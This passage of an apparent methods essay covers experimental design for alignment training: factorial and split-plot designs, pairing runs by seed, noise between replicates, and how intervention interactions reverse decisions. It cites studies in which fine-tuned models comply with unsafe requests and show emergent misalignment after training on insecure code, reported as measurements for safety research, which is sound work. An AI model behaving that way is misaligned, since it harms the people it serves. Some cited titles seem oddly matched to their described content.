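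For each base model, Harada and colleagues also checked whether pairs of datasets improved the same tests. The results varied substantially between base models, and a pair with similar effects in one could have unrelated or opposite effects in another. They call this similarity in effects "synergy", but it is a correlation between separate training runs. When two datasets that improve the same tests are combined, they may be redundant or their effects may add up. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of all ten datasets, but a single mixture can't show which pairs interact.

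These tests mostly measured skills, so alignment data may behave differently. Still, the results weaken the case for testing interactions on only one small model. If a single dataset's effect varies between base models of similar size, the interaction between two datasets may vary too. A team that has enough compute for a few extra fine-tunes would learn more from repeating its most promising comparison on a second model family than on another variant of the first.

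### When an interaction changes the decision

Most interactions make a prediction less accurate without changing which interventions a team should use. Let *b* be the number of points an intervention removes from the misalignment rate when used alone, and let *w* be the number of those points it loses when another intervention is on. In the combined recipe, it removes

*b* − *w*

points. It does harm there only if *w* is greater than *b*, meaning that the interaction exceeds the intervention's own benefit. In terms of the main effect *M* and the halved interaction *I*, the effect changes sign when *I* is larger than *M*, ignoring their signs.

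| Intervention | Combined with | *b* | *w* | Benefit in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering (invented example)** | documents | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| **Leaving out forum posts (Li and colleagues)** | preference training | 8.1 | 19.5 | −11.4 |

The filter that Tice and colleagues tested may also have crossed this line in the comparison where it seemed to backfire.

When two interventions both help alone, using both is worse than using the better one only if *w* is greater than the smaller of their two benefits. An interaction is therefore less likely to make a strong intervention worth dropping than a weak one added to it. For example, if documents remove 20 points and a filter removes 3, an interaction of 5 points means that using both removes only 18, so the team should drop the filter. A team that misses the interaction and uses both loses only 2 points.

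Reversals become more common when an intervention has to remove at least *c* points to justify its compute or side effects, because the team should then drop it whenever *w* is greater than *b* − *c*. With a threshold of 3 points, the invented filter is worth using alone but not with the documents, even though it still lowers the rate.

The cause of an interaction helps determine which kind of mistake is likely. An intervention can lose all its benefit if another one teaches the same lesson or if the rate is already close to zero, but neither of these can by itself make the intervention harmful. If each intervention multiplies the rate by some number below 1, the combination always has the lowest rate. To become harmful, an intervention has to undo part of the other one or interfere with how it works, as leaving out the forum posts seems to have done. A team that is worried only about overlap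 can therefore combine as many interventions as its compute allows, as long as it accepts that some will add little.

A simple model gives an idea of how often effects change sign. Suppose main effects and halved interactions are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ<sub>M</sub> and σ<sub>I</sub>. The probability that turning on one other intervention reverses the sign of an effect is

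(2/π) arctan(σ<sub>I</sub>/σ<sub>M</sub>).

Suppose interactions are a quarter the size of main effects, the ratio Frey considers typical in engineering. With two interventions, the probability that an intervention's effect in the full recipe has the opposite sign from its effect on the baseline is 16 percent. With five, it is 30 percent, because each intervention has four two-way interactions that can add up or cancel.

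Most of the reversals involve interventions with small main effects, so the problem is less serious than these figures suggest. For an intervention whose main effect equals σ<sub>M</sub>, the risk of reversal with five interventions is only about 5 percent. The model also assumes that interactions are as likely to help as to hurt, and that interventions with large main effects don't have larger interactions. The engineering record contradicts both assumptions, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

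### Evidence that would settle it

Published examples can't show how common reversals are in alignment training. Researchers have more reason to write up a filter that backfires than one that improves scores by the usual few points, and many studies leave out the combinations needed to detect either result. To get a useful estimate, researchers would need to choose a set of interventions before anyone knows how they interact, then report results for every pair.

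For small fine-tunes, this would take little compute. A resolution V fraction can test ten interventions in 128 runs and estimate all 45 two-way interactions if higher-order interactions are small. If replicates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would be about 0.35 points for each halved interaction and 0.7 for each *w*. At half a GPU hour per run, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the training would take 64 GPU hours and cost about $112 at the price Tice and colleagues assume. Researchers could count how many of the 45 pairs contain an intervention that helps alone and hurts in combination, then retrain those pairs with new seeds, since some apparent reversals will be due to noise. Repeating the experiment on another base model would show whether the same pairs interact there.

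Interactions between pretraining and later stages are harder to survey because small fine-tunes can't reveal them. The most practical source of evidence is the studies that developers already run. For example, a study might train a baseline, a model with new pretraining data, and a model with both the new data and better post-training. Adding a model with only the better post-training would complete the two-by-two table. That model can start from the baseline's pretrained checkpoint, so it requires only one extra round of post-training.

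## How much identical runs differ, and how to group runs by seed and checkpoint

The noise between identical runs affects how many models a team needs to train. With 16 balanced runs, the standard error of a main effect is half of σ, the standard deviation between replicates. That is 1 point if σ is 2 points, as in most of the invented examples above, but 2.2 points if σ is 4.4. A team that can't train more models can sometimes reduce the noise by grouping runs so that it compares models that share a seed or a checkpoint.

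### What happens when only the seed changes

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instructions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with between 73 and 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. The range of five normally distributed values averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. That probably overstates the usual variation between seeds, because this was the most extreme case and the models' answers also involved some random sampling.

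Fine-tuned models complied much more often than the originals in every combination, despite the variation between seeds. But that variation could easily have hidden a smaller effect. For example, the Llama models complied more often on average when their answers were sampled with more randomness, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have concluded the opposite.

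*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compared datasets and recipes for a model that reasons in Greek. After weeks of comparisons, the team retrained one configuration with new seeds, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or recipe the team had measured, so they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points nine times out of ten would have required about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting 3.2 points would have required about 40.

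Some other measures varied much less. All three models reasoned in Greek on nearly every question, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers that left out the requested final line was 10, 41 and 3 percent across the three runs. A team therefore can't assume that the noise it found on one test will be the same on another.

Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, ran a small factorial experiment on teaching a 1.1-billion-parameter model to use software tools, varying the training data (narrow or diverse) and the learning rate (low or high). The largest effect appeared at the low learning rate, where the model trained on diverse data correctly avoided calling a tool on 58 percent of the 72 prompts that needed none, compared with 38 percent for the model trained on narrow data.

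Santillana then started a second run of the narrow configuration with a new seed. It stopped after 40 percent of training, but by then the two seeds differed by 18 points, about as much as the two datasets did at the same stage (17 points). Santillana now treats the dataset effect as a hypothesis. The noise also varied between configurations, although the usual variance formulas assume the same σ for all of them. The two narrow runs gave different results on 13 of the 72 prompts, but two runs with diverse data and the high learning rate did so on only 3.

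A seed can also change whether a model seems to have a problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models, with two seeds each, for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. All three of those models got worse with both seeds, so the seeds disagreed less than the significance results suggest. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, lost 1.0 points of alignment on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.1 with the other. But a researcher who used only the seed with the smaller drop would have reported no significant effect. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, written by members of the team that discovered the effect, recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup.

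Some interventions have effects larger than the variation between repeated runs. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a safety-training method that reduced a small model's sensitivity to the template around a prompt from 23.8 to 11.9 points. Both figures are averages over three seeds, which varied by 2.4 and 1.0 points respectively. In pretraining, *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text, using five 400-million-parameter models for each. The worst model from one method scored higher than the best from the other. But larger runs are rarely repeated. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for most of its models and notes that this is uncommon in pretraining comparisons of models with billions of parameters.

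A few replicates of one configuration give only a rough estimate of σ. For the three Greek runs, the estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Spreading the replicates across configurations, as Sengupta did in the 16-run experiment, is better. If a team trains ten configurations with two seeds each, pooling the ten differences between seeds gives an estimate of σ with a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 1.75 times its value, provided that σ is similar across configurations.

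### Why more test prompts can't replace more runs

Changing the seed can make a model better or worse overall, or better on some questions and worse on others. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of agent in small simulated worlds, estimates these two kinds of variation separately. The second kind mostly cancels out over a long test. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned an older language model with five seeds. On a test of yes-or-no questions, two runs typically gave different answers to about 5 percent, although the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was at most half a percentage point.

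Let σ<sub>run</sub> be the standard deviation of the overall differences between runs, and σ<sub>eval</sub> the standard deviation of a single test result within a run. If a team trains *r* runs and tests each on *m* independent samples, the variance of the average score is

σ<sub>run</sub>²/*r* + σ<sub>eval</sub>²/(*rm*).

Only the second term shrinks as *m* grows. For a harmful action that occurs 40 percent of the time, σ<sub>eval</sub> is about 49 points. If σ<sub>run</sub> is 2 points, the standard errors are:

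| Runs | Test samples per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| **1** | 4,000 | 2.1 |
| **1** | unlimited | 2.0 |
| **4** | 250 | 1.8 |
| **4** | 1,000 | 1.3 |

Four runs with 250 samples each give a more precise average than one run with an unlimited number.

The best number of samples depends on the price of training a model, *c*<sub>run</sub>, and of one test sample, *c*<sub>eval</sub>. A budget of *C* pays for *C*/(*c*<sub>run</sub> + *m* *c*<sub>eval</sub>) runs. Putting this in place of *r* gives a variance of

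(σ<sub>run</sub>² + σ<sub>eval</sub>²/*m*)(*c*<sub>run</sub> + *m* *c*<sub>eval</sub>)/*C*.

When we multiply out the brackets, two terms depend on *m*. One is *m*σ<sub>run</sub>²*c*<sub>eval</sub>, which grows with *m*, and the other is σ<sub>eval</sub>²*c*<sub>run</sub>/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of samples is

*m* = (σ<sub>eval</sub>/σ<sub>run</sub>) × √(*c*<sub>run</sub>/*c*<sub>eval</sub>).

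The total budget does not appear in this formula, so a team with a larger budget should train more models and keep the test the same length.

Suppose a test sample costs a tenth of a cent. The best number of samples is then about 720 for a fine-tune that takes half a GPU hour and costs $0.88. Using 4,174 instead would roughly double the variance for the same budget, because the team would spend most of its money on testing. For a model that costs $35,000 to train, the best number is about 145,000. Most tests contain fewer questions than that, so the team should use every question it has. If each sample is a long agentic task that costs $1, the best number is 23 for the fine-tune and about 4,600 for the $35,000 model.

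Teams usually give all their models the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel out when the models are compared. This makes the relevant σ<sub>eval</sub> smaller, which favors shorter tests and more runs.

### The error bars in the Tice experiment

Tice and colleagues calculate their error bars by asking a single trained model eight versions of each question. These bars are too wide for comparing two trained models, because every model saw the same eight versions, and a phrasing that raises all the scores widens each bar but cancels out in the difference. The bars are too narrow for judging a training configuration, because they leave out variation between training runs. With documents throughout training, the misalignment rate was 13.2 ± 1.5 percent without the filter and 15.6 ± 1.4 percent with it. Neither margin includes how much the rate would change if the same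 configuration were trained again.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They cite research that found training dynamics "surprisingly stable across seeds", and they report scores at several checkpoints during midtraining. Checkpoints from one run can show short-term fluctuations, but they share a seed and early history, so their scores may be similar even when a second run's scores would differ.

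In Tice and colleagues' tests of general ability, the baseline scored 85 percent on the ARC-Easy science questions, the model with documents throughout training scored 74, and the model with both the documents and the filter scored 84. The filter may have prevented a loss that the documents cause. But the 74 may also be partly bad luck, since they suggest that a different order of the training data could cause such fluctuations.

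Researchers who lack the compute to retrain sometimes repeat only the test. *SHARD* (2026) describes answering 50 prompts five times with the same trained model, and acknowledges that this does not replace retraining with several seeds. Significance tests based on prompts have the same limitation. Santillana's dataset effect had a *p*-value of 0.00006, because 15 of the 72 prompts favored the diverse data and none favored the narrow data. This was strong evidence that the two trained models differed, but weak evidence that the datasets caused the difference.

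### Comparing runs that share a seed

Fisher had a similar problem with soil fertility, which varies across a field. A treatment that happened to get the best soil would look better than it was. Fisher divided the field into blocks of neighboring plots and randomly assigned every treatment to plots within each block. Comparing treatments only within blocks removed the fertility differences between blocks from the comparison.

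A seed can serve as a block in model training. The team trains both the baseline and the model with added documents using seed 1, then trains another pair using seed 2, and so on. These misalignment rates are invented:

| Seed | Baseline | With documents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40% | 21% | 19 |
| **2** | 44% | 24% | 20 |
| **3** | 37% | 17% | 20 |

The rates in each column vary by 7 points, but the reductions vary by only 1. An analyst who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 2.9 points for the average reduction. The standard error is 0.3 points when calculated from the three differences.

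If both configurations have variance σ² and their scores with the same seed have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ),

compared with 2σ² for runs with separate seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 when comparing tax policies in a simulated economy. At a correlation of 0.9, sharing seeds is worth as much as ten times the number of runs. In one comparison, the interval for a policy's effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.097 to +0.018 when Sharma treated the runs as independent, and from −0.052 to −0.027 with the pairs. The likely reason is that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the simulated government learned, and the new policy made only small adjustments to it.

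Pairing runs by seed may help much less with language models, especially when the intervention changes the training data. If a filter removes 9 percent of the documents, the same seed will usually put the remaining ones in a different order than in the unfiltered run, so the two models train on different text almost from the start. These early differences can grow over thousands of updates, and the final scores may be hardly more alike than if the two runs had started from different weights. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same finished model share nearly all their starting weights whatever the seed, so a common seed helps even less.

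A team can try to preserve the correlation by replacing only the documents that need to change and leaving the rest in their original positions. Bordt and Pawelczyk made this kind of comparison using the same initial weights and data order as their baseline. Pairing should work better for interventions that don't change the data. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* compares optimizer settings this way, and one setting did worse than another with every seed at all three training budgets.

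Sharing seeds leaves the variance of the comparison unchanged if ρ is zero and increases it if ρ is negative. In small experiments, pairing also makes the noise harder to estimate. With four pairs, the team has only four differences to estimate it from, so a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, compared with 2.45 for eight separate runs. The paired interval is therefore likely to be narrower only if ρ is above about 0.4. A team that doubts ρ is that high can still share seeds but calculate the interval as if the runs were independent, which tends to make the interval too wide when ρ is positive.

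### Splitting eight configurations between two seeds

Sharing a seed also works in a factorial design. If all *N* runs use the same seed, its overall effect adds equally to both halves of every contrast and cancels, leaving a variance of 4σ²(1 − ρ)/*N*. But an intervention may work better with some seeds than others. For example, the documents might remove 20 points with one seed and 14 with another, and a team that used only one seed could not detect this difference.

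Suppose the team wants two seeds but can afford only eight runs, one for each combination of A, B and C. It can divide them by their sign in the ABC column of the table of signs:

| Seed 1 (ABC minus) | Seed 2 (ABC plus) |
|---|---|
| none | A |
| A, B | B |
| A, C | C |
| B, C | A, B, C |

Each intervention is on in two of the four runs with each seed. If seed 2 raises every score by 3 points, it raises the average with A and the average without A equally, so the estimate for A does not change. The estimate for the interaction AB does not change either, because two runs with each seed have plus signs and two have minus signs. The plus signs belong to the baseline and the model with A and B for seed 1, and to the model with only C and the model with all three interventions for seed 2.

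The 3-point difference between seeds biases only the estimate of the three-way interaction, ABC. The runs with a plus sign in that estimate all use seed 2 and those with a minus sign all use seed 1, so the estimate includes the full 3 points. The team can't use it, but this matters little if three-way interactions are negligible. If the team had instead used seed 2 for all four runs with A, it would have lost the estimate of A's main effect.

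The same split helps with other changes that affect several runs at once. For example, a cluster may train only four models at a time, or the model that grades the answers may get an update halfway through the project. Splitting a fractional factorial into blocks can lose more information. The 16-run design for five interventions already uses every contrast, so dividing it into two blocks means losing the estimate of a two-way interaction.

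### Several models from one checkpoint

A pretraining intervention needs a new base model for each setting, while fine-tuning interventions can share one. Farmers had a similar imbalance, because some treatments were practical only on large areas of land. *Towards a unified language in experimental designs propagated by a software framework* (2023) describes a split-plot design of Fisher's in which 12 crop varieties grew on 36 patches, three for each variety, and each patch contained three plots with different amounts of fertilizer.

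Industry also uses split-plot designs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) recounts a textbook example from a paper mill, where workers prepare each batch of pulp by one of three methods, divide it into samples, and cook the samples at four temperatures. *Teaching Split Plot Experiments With a Boomerang Tin* (2019) explains that the design amounts to two nested experiments, each with its own random error. In the mill, one error comes from differences between batches and the other from differences between samples of the same batch.

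In model training, the base model takes the place of the batch. Suppose a team trains *W* base models, half of them with a pretraining intervention. From these it makes *N* final models, the same number from each base, and applies a fine-tuning intervention to half of the models from each. Let σ<sub>W</sub> be the standard deviation between base models trained in the same way, and σ<sub>S</sub> the standard deviation between final models made in the same way from one base. The variance of the pretraining intervention's main effect is

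4(σ<sub>W</sub>²/*W* + σ<sub>S</sub>²/*N*).

For the fine-tuning intervention, it is

4σ<sub>S</sub>²/*N*.

The first term disappears from the second formula because every base model has fine-tunes with and without the intervention, so the base model's own effect cancels when they are compared. It also cancels when estimating the interaction between the two interventions, and half the estimated interaction has the same variance, 4σ<sub>S</sub>²/*N*. This makes the design useful for testing whether a change to pretraining alters the effect of later training. But the formulas assume that an unusually good or bad base model shifts all its fine-tunes equally. If the fine-tuning intervention happens to work better on one base model than on another, the team can mistake this for an interaction, especially with only two base models.

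Few researchers have measured both standard deviations. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports enough to calculate them for one safety test. With one base model and four post-training seeds, the average score for a data recipe had a standard error of 2.93 points. With two base models and one seed each, it was 2.43, so two final models from separate bases gave a more precise average than four from the same base. These figures imply a σ<sub>W</sub> of about 2.7 points and a σ<sub>S</sub> of about 2.1.

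The models that Tice and colleagues trained include a small split-plot experiment. They had one base model trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, each with 550 billion tokens. They then continued training each of them for 1 billion tokens, half of which came from documents about well-behaved AI. The table gives the misalignment rates before post-training:

| | No documents | Documents in continued pretraining | Change |
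|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered base** | 44.7% | 0.9% | −43.8 |
| **Filtered base** | 30.9% | 2.8% | −28.1 |

The four models took about 1,102 billion tokens of training. If each had started from scratch, they would have taken 2,202 billion.

The documents have a main effect of −36.0 points and the filter has one of −6.0. With *W* = 2 and *N* = 4, the variance of the estimated effect is σ<sub>S</sub>² for the documents and 2σ<sub>W</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>² for the filter. If the standard deviations from the other safety test applied here, the standard errors would be 2.1 and 4.4 points. The documents' effect would then be about 17 standard errors from zero, but the filter's would be only 1.4.

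These standard errors are only illustrative, because they come from different models and a different test, and a rate of 0.9 percent is too close to zero to vary much. The comparison also isn't perfectly clean, because the models without documents did not get the extra billion tokens, so part of the documents' apparent effect may come from additional training. Also, O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained the unfiltered base for their own study.

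The next table shows how the same experiment would change with more models. It uses the same two standard deviations and assumes that every final model gets 1 billion further tokens, with or without documents.

| Base models | Final models | Tokens (billions) | Standard error, filter | Standard error, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 1,104 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| **2** | 16 | 1,116 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
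| **4** | 8 | 2,208 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| **8** | 8 | 4,408 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Adding twelve more continuations increases the training by only 1 percent and halves the error in the estimate for the documents, but it hardly improves the estimate for the filter. In the last row, every final model has its own base, so the differences between base models no longer cancel. As a result, the estimate for the documents is less precise than in the first row, despite four times as much training.

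### Fine-tunes are not new tests of pretraining

In the design with two base models and 16 final models, an analyst could easily make the mistake of comparing the eight models from the filtered base with the eight from the unfiltered one as if they were 16 independent runs. The ordinary formula would then give a standard error of 1.0 points for the filter's effect, when the correct figure is 4.0. If the filter had no effect, the analyst would still find a statistically significant one about 58 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

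Adding more models from the same two bases makes the mistake worse. With 100 from each, the false positive rate would be about 88 percent. The calculated standard error keeps shrinking, but the chance difference between the two base models stays the same. *AgroDesign* (2026), which describes software for analyzing agricultural experiments, says that confusing the two kinds of error is a common source of wrong conclusions in applied research.

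After post-training, Tice and colleagues' results contain only two comparisons of the filter at the level of pretraining, and they point in opposite directions. With instructions only in the prompt, the filter lowered the misalignment rate by 3 to 4 points in the models without documents and in those that got them only in midtraining or continued pretraining. These three comparisons count as one because they all start from the same pair of pretraining runs. If the filtered run happened to turn out well, that would lower the rate in all three. Adding documents throughout training required new pretraining runs, and there the filter raised the rate.

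To avoid this mistake, the analyst can average the results of all the final models from each base and treat that average as a single result. The number of base models then limits how small an effect the team can detect. Given the standard deviations above, with two bases per setting and two final models from each, the filter would have to change the rate by about 13 points to reach significance at the 5 percent level. With three bases per setting, about 7 points would be enough. With only one base per setting, the team cannot estimate σ<sub>W</sub> from its own results.

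A team in that position can borrow an estimate of σ<sub>W</sub> from replicates of a smaller model, if it is willing to assume that the noise is similar at full size. Otherwise it can report only that one base model scored better than the other, without attributing the difference to the intervention. If the intervention adds documents, the team can instead add them in continued pretraining and compare models from the same base. Finding out whether a filter on pretraining data works requires training more base models.

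## One budget of sixteen runs, spent under each approach

The choice of design depends on interactions, noise and what the team wants from its runs. A team that wants to measure effects, perhaps to publish them, needs estimates close to the true effects. If the team only wants to choose a recipe, the chosen model needs to do nearly as well as the best one available, even if nobody knows exactly why it does. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) defines regret as the gap between the expected outcome of the best option and that of the chosen one.

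Higbee (2026) argues in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* that some quantities matter much more to a decision than others, an objection to the usual advice to aim for precise estimates. Higbee's method uses a first wave of data to work out which quantities could change the choice, then designs a second wave to measure those. In a reanalysis of Progresa, an experiment that paid families to keep their children in school, Higbee estimates that such a second wave would cut regret by up to 70 percent compared with the original design, raising the graduation rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

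Some medical researchers make the same distinction. *Investigating the added effects of guidance in digital psychological self-care*, the plan for a trial of an online program for alcohol problems, contrasts trials that prioritize decisions with ordinary randomized trials, which prioritize conclusions. The researchers want to decide whether to add a phone interview, weekly written guidance or both to the program, and they take into account the clinicians' time as well as the effect on drinking.

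### An invented case

Suppose a baseline model picks the harmful action in 45 percent of test scenarios. Each of five interventions, used alone, would change that rate as follows. The numbers are invented, and the letters don't stand for particular interventions.

| Intervention | Change when used alone |
|---|---|
| **A** | −2 points |
| **B** | −18 points |
| **C** | −8 points |
| **D** | −4 points |
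| **E** | 0 points |

B and D overlap, so together they remove 16 points instead of 22. Nothing else interacts. Replicates have a standard deviation of σ = 3 points, and the team has enough compute for 16 runs.

The best recipe is A, B and C, with a rate of 17 percent. Adding D raises the rate to 19 percent, because D has a benefit of 4 points but reduces B's benefit by 6. E makes no difference. The team doesn't know any of this when it chooses its design.

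### What each design would show

To change one intervention at a time, the team trains the baseline six times and each intervention twice. Each comparison has a standard error of √(9/6 + 9/2), or 2.45 points. A full factorial can test four interventions with one run per combination, or three with two seeds per combination. The half fraction I = ABCDE tests all five. The full factorials and the half fraction each have a standard error of 1.5 points, because the precision of these balanced designs depends only on the total number of runs. The team could also start with the eight-run fraction D = AB, E = AC, which has a standard error of 2.1 points, and keep eight runs in reserve.

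This table gives the average readings the team would get if it could repeat each experiment many times:

| | One at a time | Half fraction | Eight-run fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| **B** | −18 | −15 | −15 |
| **C** | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| **D** | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B and D (halved interaction)** | not measured | +3 | mixed into A |
| **Standard error** | 2.45 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

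The one-at-a-time readings are correct on average, but only for each intervention used alone. A team that adopts whatever appears to help will keep D about 95 percent of the time. It will expect A, B, C and D together to give a rate of 13 percent but will get 19 percent.

Even a test of the finished recipe might not alert the team. The 13 percent prediction is the sum of four noisy differences that share a baseline, so its standard error is 5.6 points. If the team compared it with one new run, the gap would have a standard error of 6.4 points, so a shortfall of 6 points would look like noise.

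With a full factorial, the team has to leave out at least one intervention before it has any data. If it leaves out E, it loses nothing and gets the same results for the other four as the half fraction, with no aliasing. If it leaves out B, it will probably choose A, C and D, at 31 percent. Testing only B, C and D, with two seeds per combination, gives a direct estimate of the noise, but the best recipe it can find is B and C, at 19 percent.

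The half fraction tests every intervention and estimates the interaction between B and D, but the estimate of +3 is only two standard errors from zero. A test at the 5 percent level would detect the interaction about half the time, or about one time in five after correcting for testing ten interactions. The B and D contrast would be the largest of the ten in only about 56 percent of experiments, so a team that picks the largest will often choose the wrong pair.

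These figures assume that the team knows σ. Without repeated runs, it would have to rely on Lenth's method. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested that method on simulated results from this same 16-run design. When all five main effects and five of the interactions were real, the method detected fewer than 10 percent of them.

The comparison designs were built mostly from sign-reversed pairs of runs. In the same simulations, the best of these, which included some repeats, detected at least 87 percent of the main effects but fewer than half of the real interactions. It also falsely detected at least a quarter of the absent interactions. Lenth's method should work reasonably well in the invented case because ten of the 15 contrasts are truly zero, but a team with five promising interventions can't count on that.

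The eight-run fraction makes A look slightly harmful because the contrast for A adds its effect (−2) to the interaction between B and D (+3), giving +1. Sengupta warns that a small contrast can hide two large contributions with opposite signs, as happens here on a smaller scale. A team that stopped after eight runs would probably drop A even though it helps, and would keep D despite its lack of benefit.

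### The eight runs held back

After the first eight runs, B and C are clearly useful, with estimated effects seven and almost four standard errors from zero. The team is still unsure about A, D and E. If it wants a training recipe, it should leave B and C on in every remaining run and train all eight combinations of A, D and E. This tests the three uncertain interventions alongside B and C, as the team would use them in practice. The expected estimates are −2 points for A, +2 for D and 0 for E, each with a standard error of 2.1 points.

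The first eight runs can improve these estimates a little. In the four that had B on, A and D were always on together or off together, so those runs constrain the sum of the two effects but can't separate them. Including them lowers the standard error of each effect to about 1.8 points, provided that neither effect depends on C.

The team could instead train B and C four times with D and four times without it. That would measure D with the same standard error as the eight new combinations, 2.1 points, but would give no information about A or E.

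If the team wants to measure effects, the eight sign-reversed runs are a better use of the reserve. They reduce the standard error of every main effect to 1.5 points and correct the estimate of A's effect. The interaction between B and D would still be aliased with the one between C and E, but the team might reasonably attribute the +3 to B and D, because E seems to have no effect.

Higbee's approach supports using the first batch to decide what to measure next, but the mathematics relies on both waves being large. Higbee notes that two-wave methods can perform poorly when the first wave is small, and eight runs is very small. The plan works here because B and C stand out clearly. If the first batch had left the team unsure about all five interventions, fixing two of them would have been risky.

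### From readings to a recipe

In the half fraction, too, the team is almost certain to keep B, so it needs to know what each other intervention does when B is on. A *conditional main effect* is the effect of one factor at a fixed setting of another, and *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) uses them to separate some aliased effects without extra runs. For D with B on, the estimate is the main effect plus the halved interaction, −1 + 3 = +2 points. Eight of the 16 runs had B on, so the standard error is 2.1.

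That estimate is far from significant, but the team still has to include D or leave it out. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, it should choose the option that is more likely to be right. Dropping D whenever the estimate is above zero leads to the right decision in about 83 percent of experiments. If the team instead ignores the interaction because it isn't significant, it will judge D by its main effect of −1 and usually keep it.

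In *Decision-making in the multiphase optimization strategy*, Green, Smith and colleagues (2024) used real data to compare these two ways of deciding. The data came from a trial in which 1,603 women each read one of 32 versions of a leaflet about a breast cancer drug. The versions combined five possible changes, such as diagrams or quotes from patients. In an earlier analysis, researchers had screened the effects for importance and adopted four of the changes. Green and colleagues instead calculated an expected score for each version and picked the one with the highest score. For the same outcome, beliefs about the drug, that version included only three of the four changes.

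When the researchers also counted knowledge and satisfaction, the best version had just two changes, detailed information about side effects and quotes from patients, and scored 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding diagrams lowered the score to 0.403. Some of that drop may be noise, since about 50 women read each version and the analysis estimated all 31 effects. Walwyn and colleagues report that the research framework behind this trial no longer recommends the screening method.

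A team with several runs of each configuration can also avoid the problem with D by removing one intervention at a time from the full recipe. It trains the full recipe six times and each reduced version twice. On average, removing D lowers the rate by 2 points, while removing A raises it by 2. The standard error is still 2.45 points, but the comparison now measures D's effect within the full recipe, where it matters.

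With Frey's adaptive form, the team will probably drop D if it tries B first and keep D if it tries D first, unless it has enough runs for a second pass.

### Changing the noise and removing the interaction

The next table compares the plans by the true misalignment rate of the recipe the team ends up with, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. The team adopts every intervention that appears to lower the rate, however slightly. The last column assumes B and D do not interact, so the best recipe combines A, B, C and D.

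| Plan | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 | No interaction, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One at a time from the baseline** | 19.0% | 19.3% | 19.7% | 13.6% |
| **One at a time from the full recipe** | 17.0% | 17.8% | 18.9% | 13.6% |
| **Half fraction, main effects only** | 19.0% | 18.7% | 18.8% | 13.2% |
| **Half fraction, effects with B on** | 17.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| **Eight runs, then eight with B and C on** | 17.0% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
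| **Best possible** | 17.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 13.0% |

At σ = 3, the two-stage plan and the half fraction judged with B on do best, and the difference between them is too small to matter. The half fraction is easier to run because the team can train all 16 models at once. A full factorial that happened to leave out E would do as well as the half fraction.

With σ = 1, three of the plans nearly always find the best recipe. Testing one intervention at a time from the baseline still ends at 19 percent, because less noise only makes the team more certain that D helps by itself. Judging the half fraction by main effects has the same flaw. That approach does slightly better at σ = 3 than at σ = 1 only because noise sometimes leads the team to drop D.

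With σ = 6, the effects of A and D are too small to judge reliably under any plan. The balanced designs still do better than testing from the baseline, which drops C by mistake about 5 percent of the time. In the half fraction, looking only at runs with B on improves the result by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.9 when σ = 1.

If there is no interaction, the half fraction judged by main effects does best, because it uses all 16 runs for every decision. Restricting the comparison to the eight runs with B on then discards half of the data for no benefit, but this lowers the result by only about 0.3 points here, while ignoring a real interaction lowers it by 1 point at the same noise level. A team that doesn't know whether B interacts with anything should therefore use only the runs with B on.

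The invented case has an interaction strength of 3 percent by Frey and colleagues' measure, well inside their "mild" category. Interactions that are weak overall can still reverse the decision about one intervention, as they do for D.

### Why one combined run is not enough

These five interventions all change the same misalignment rate, so a run that combines them shows only their joint effect. If the team uses all sixteen runs to train eight baseline models and eight models with all five interventions, it will measure a reduction of 26 points with a standard error of 1.5.

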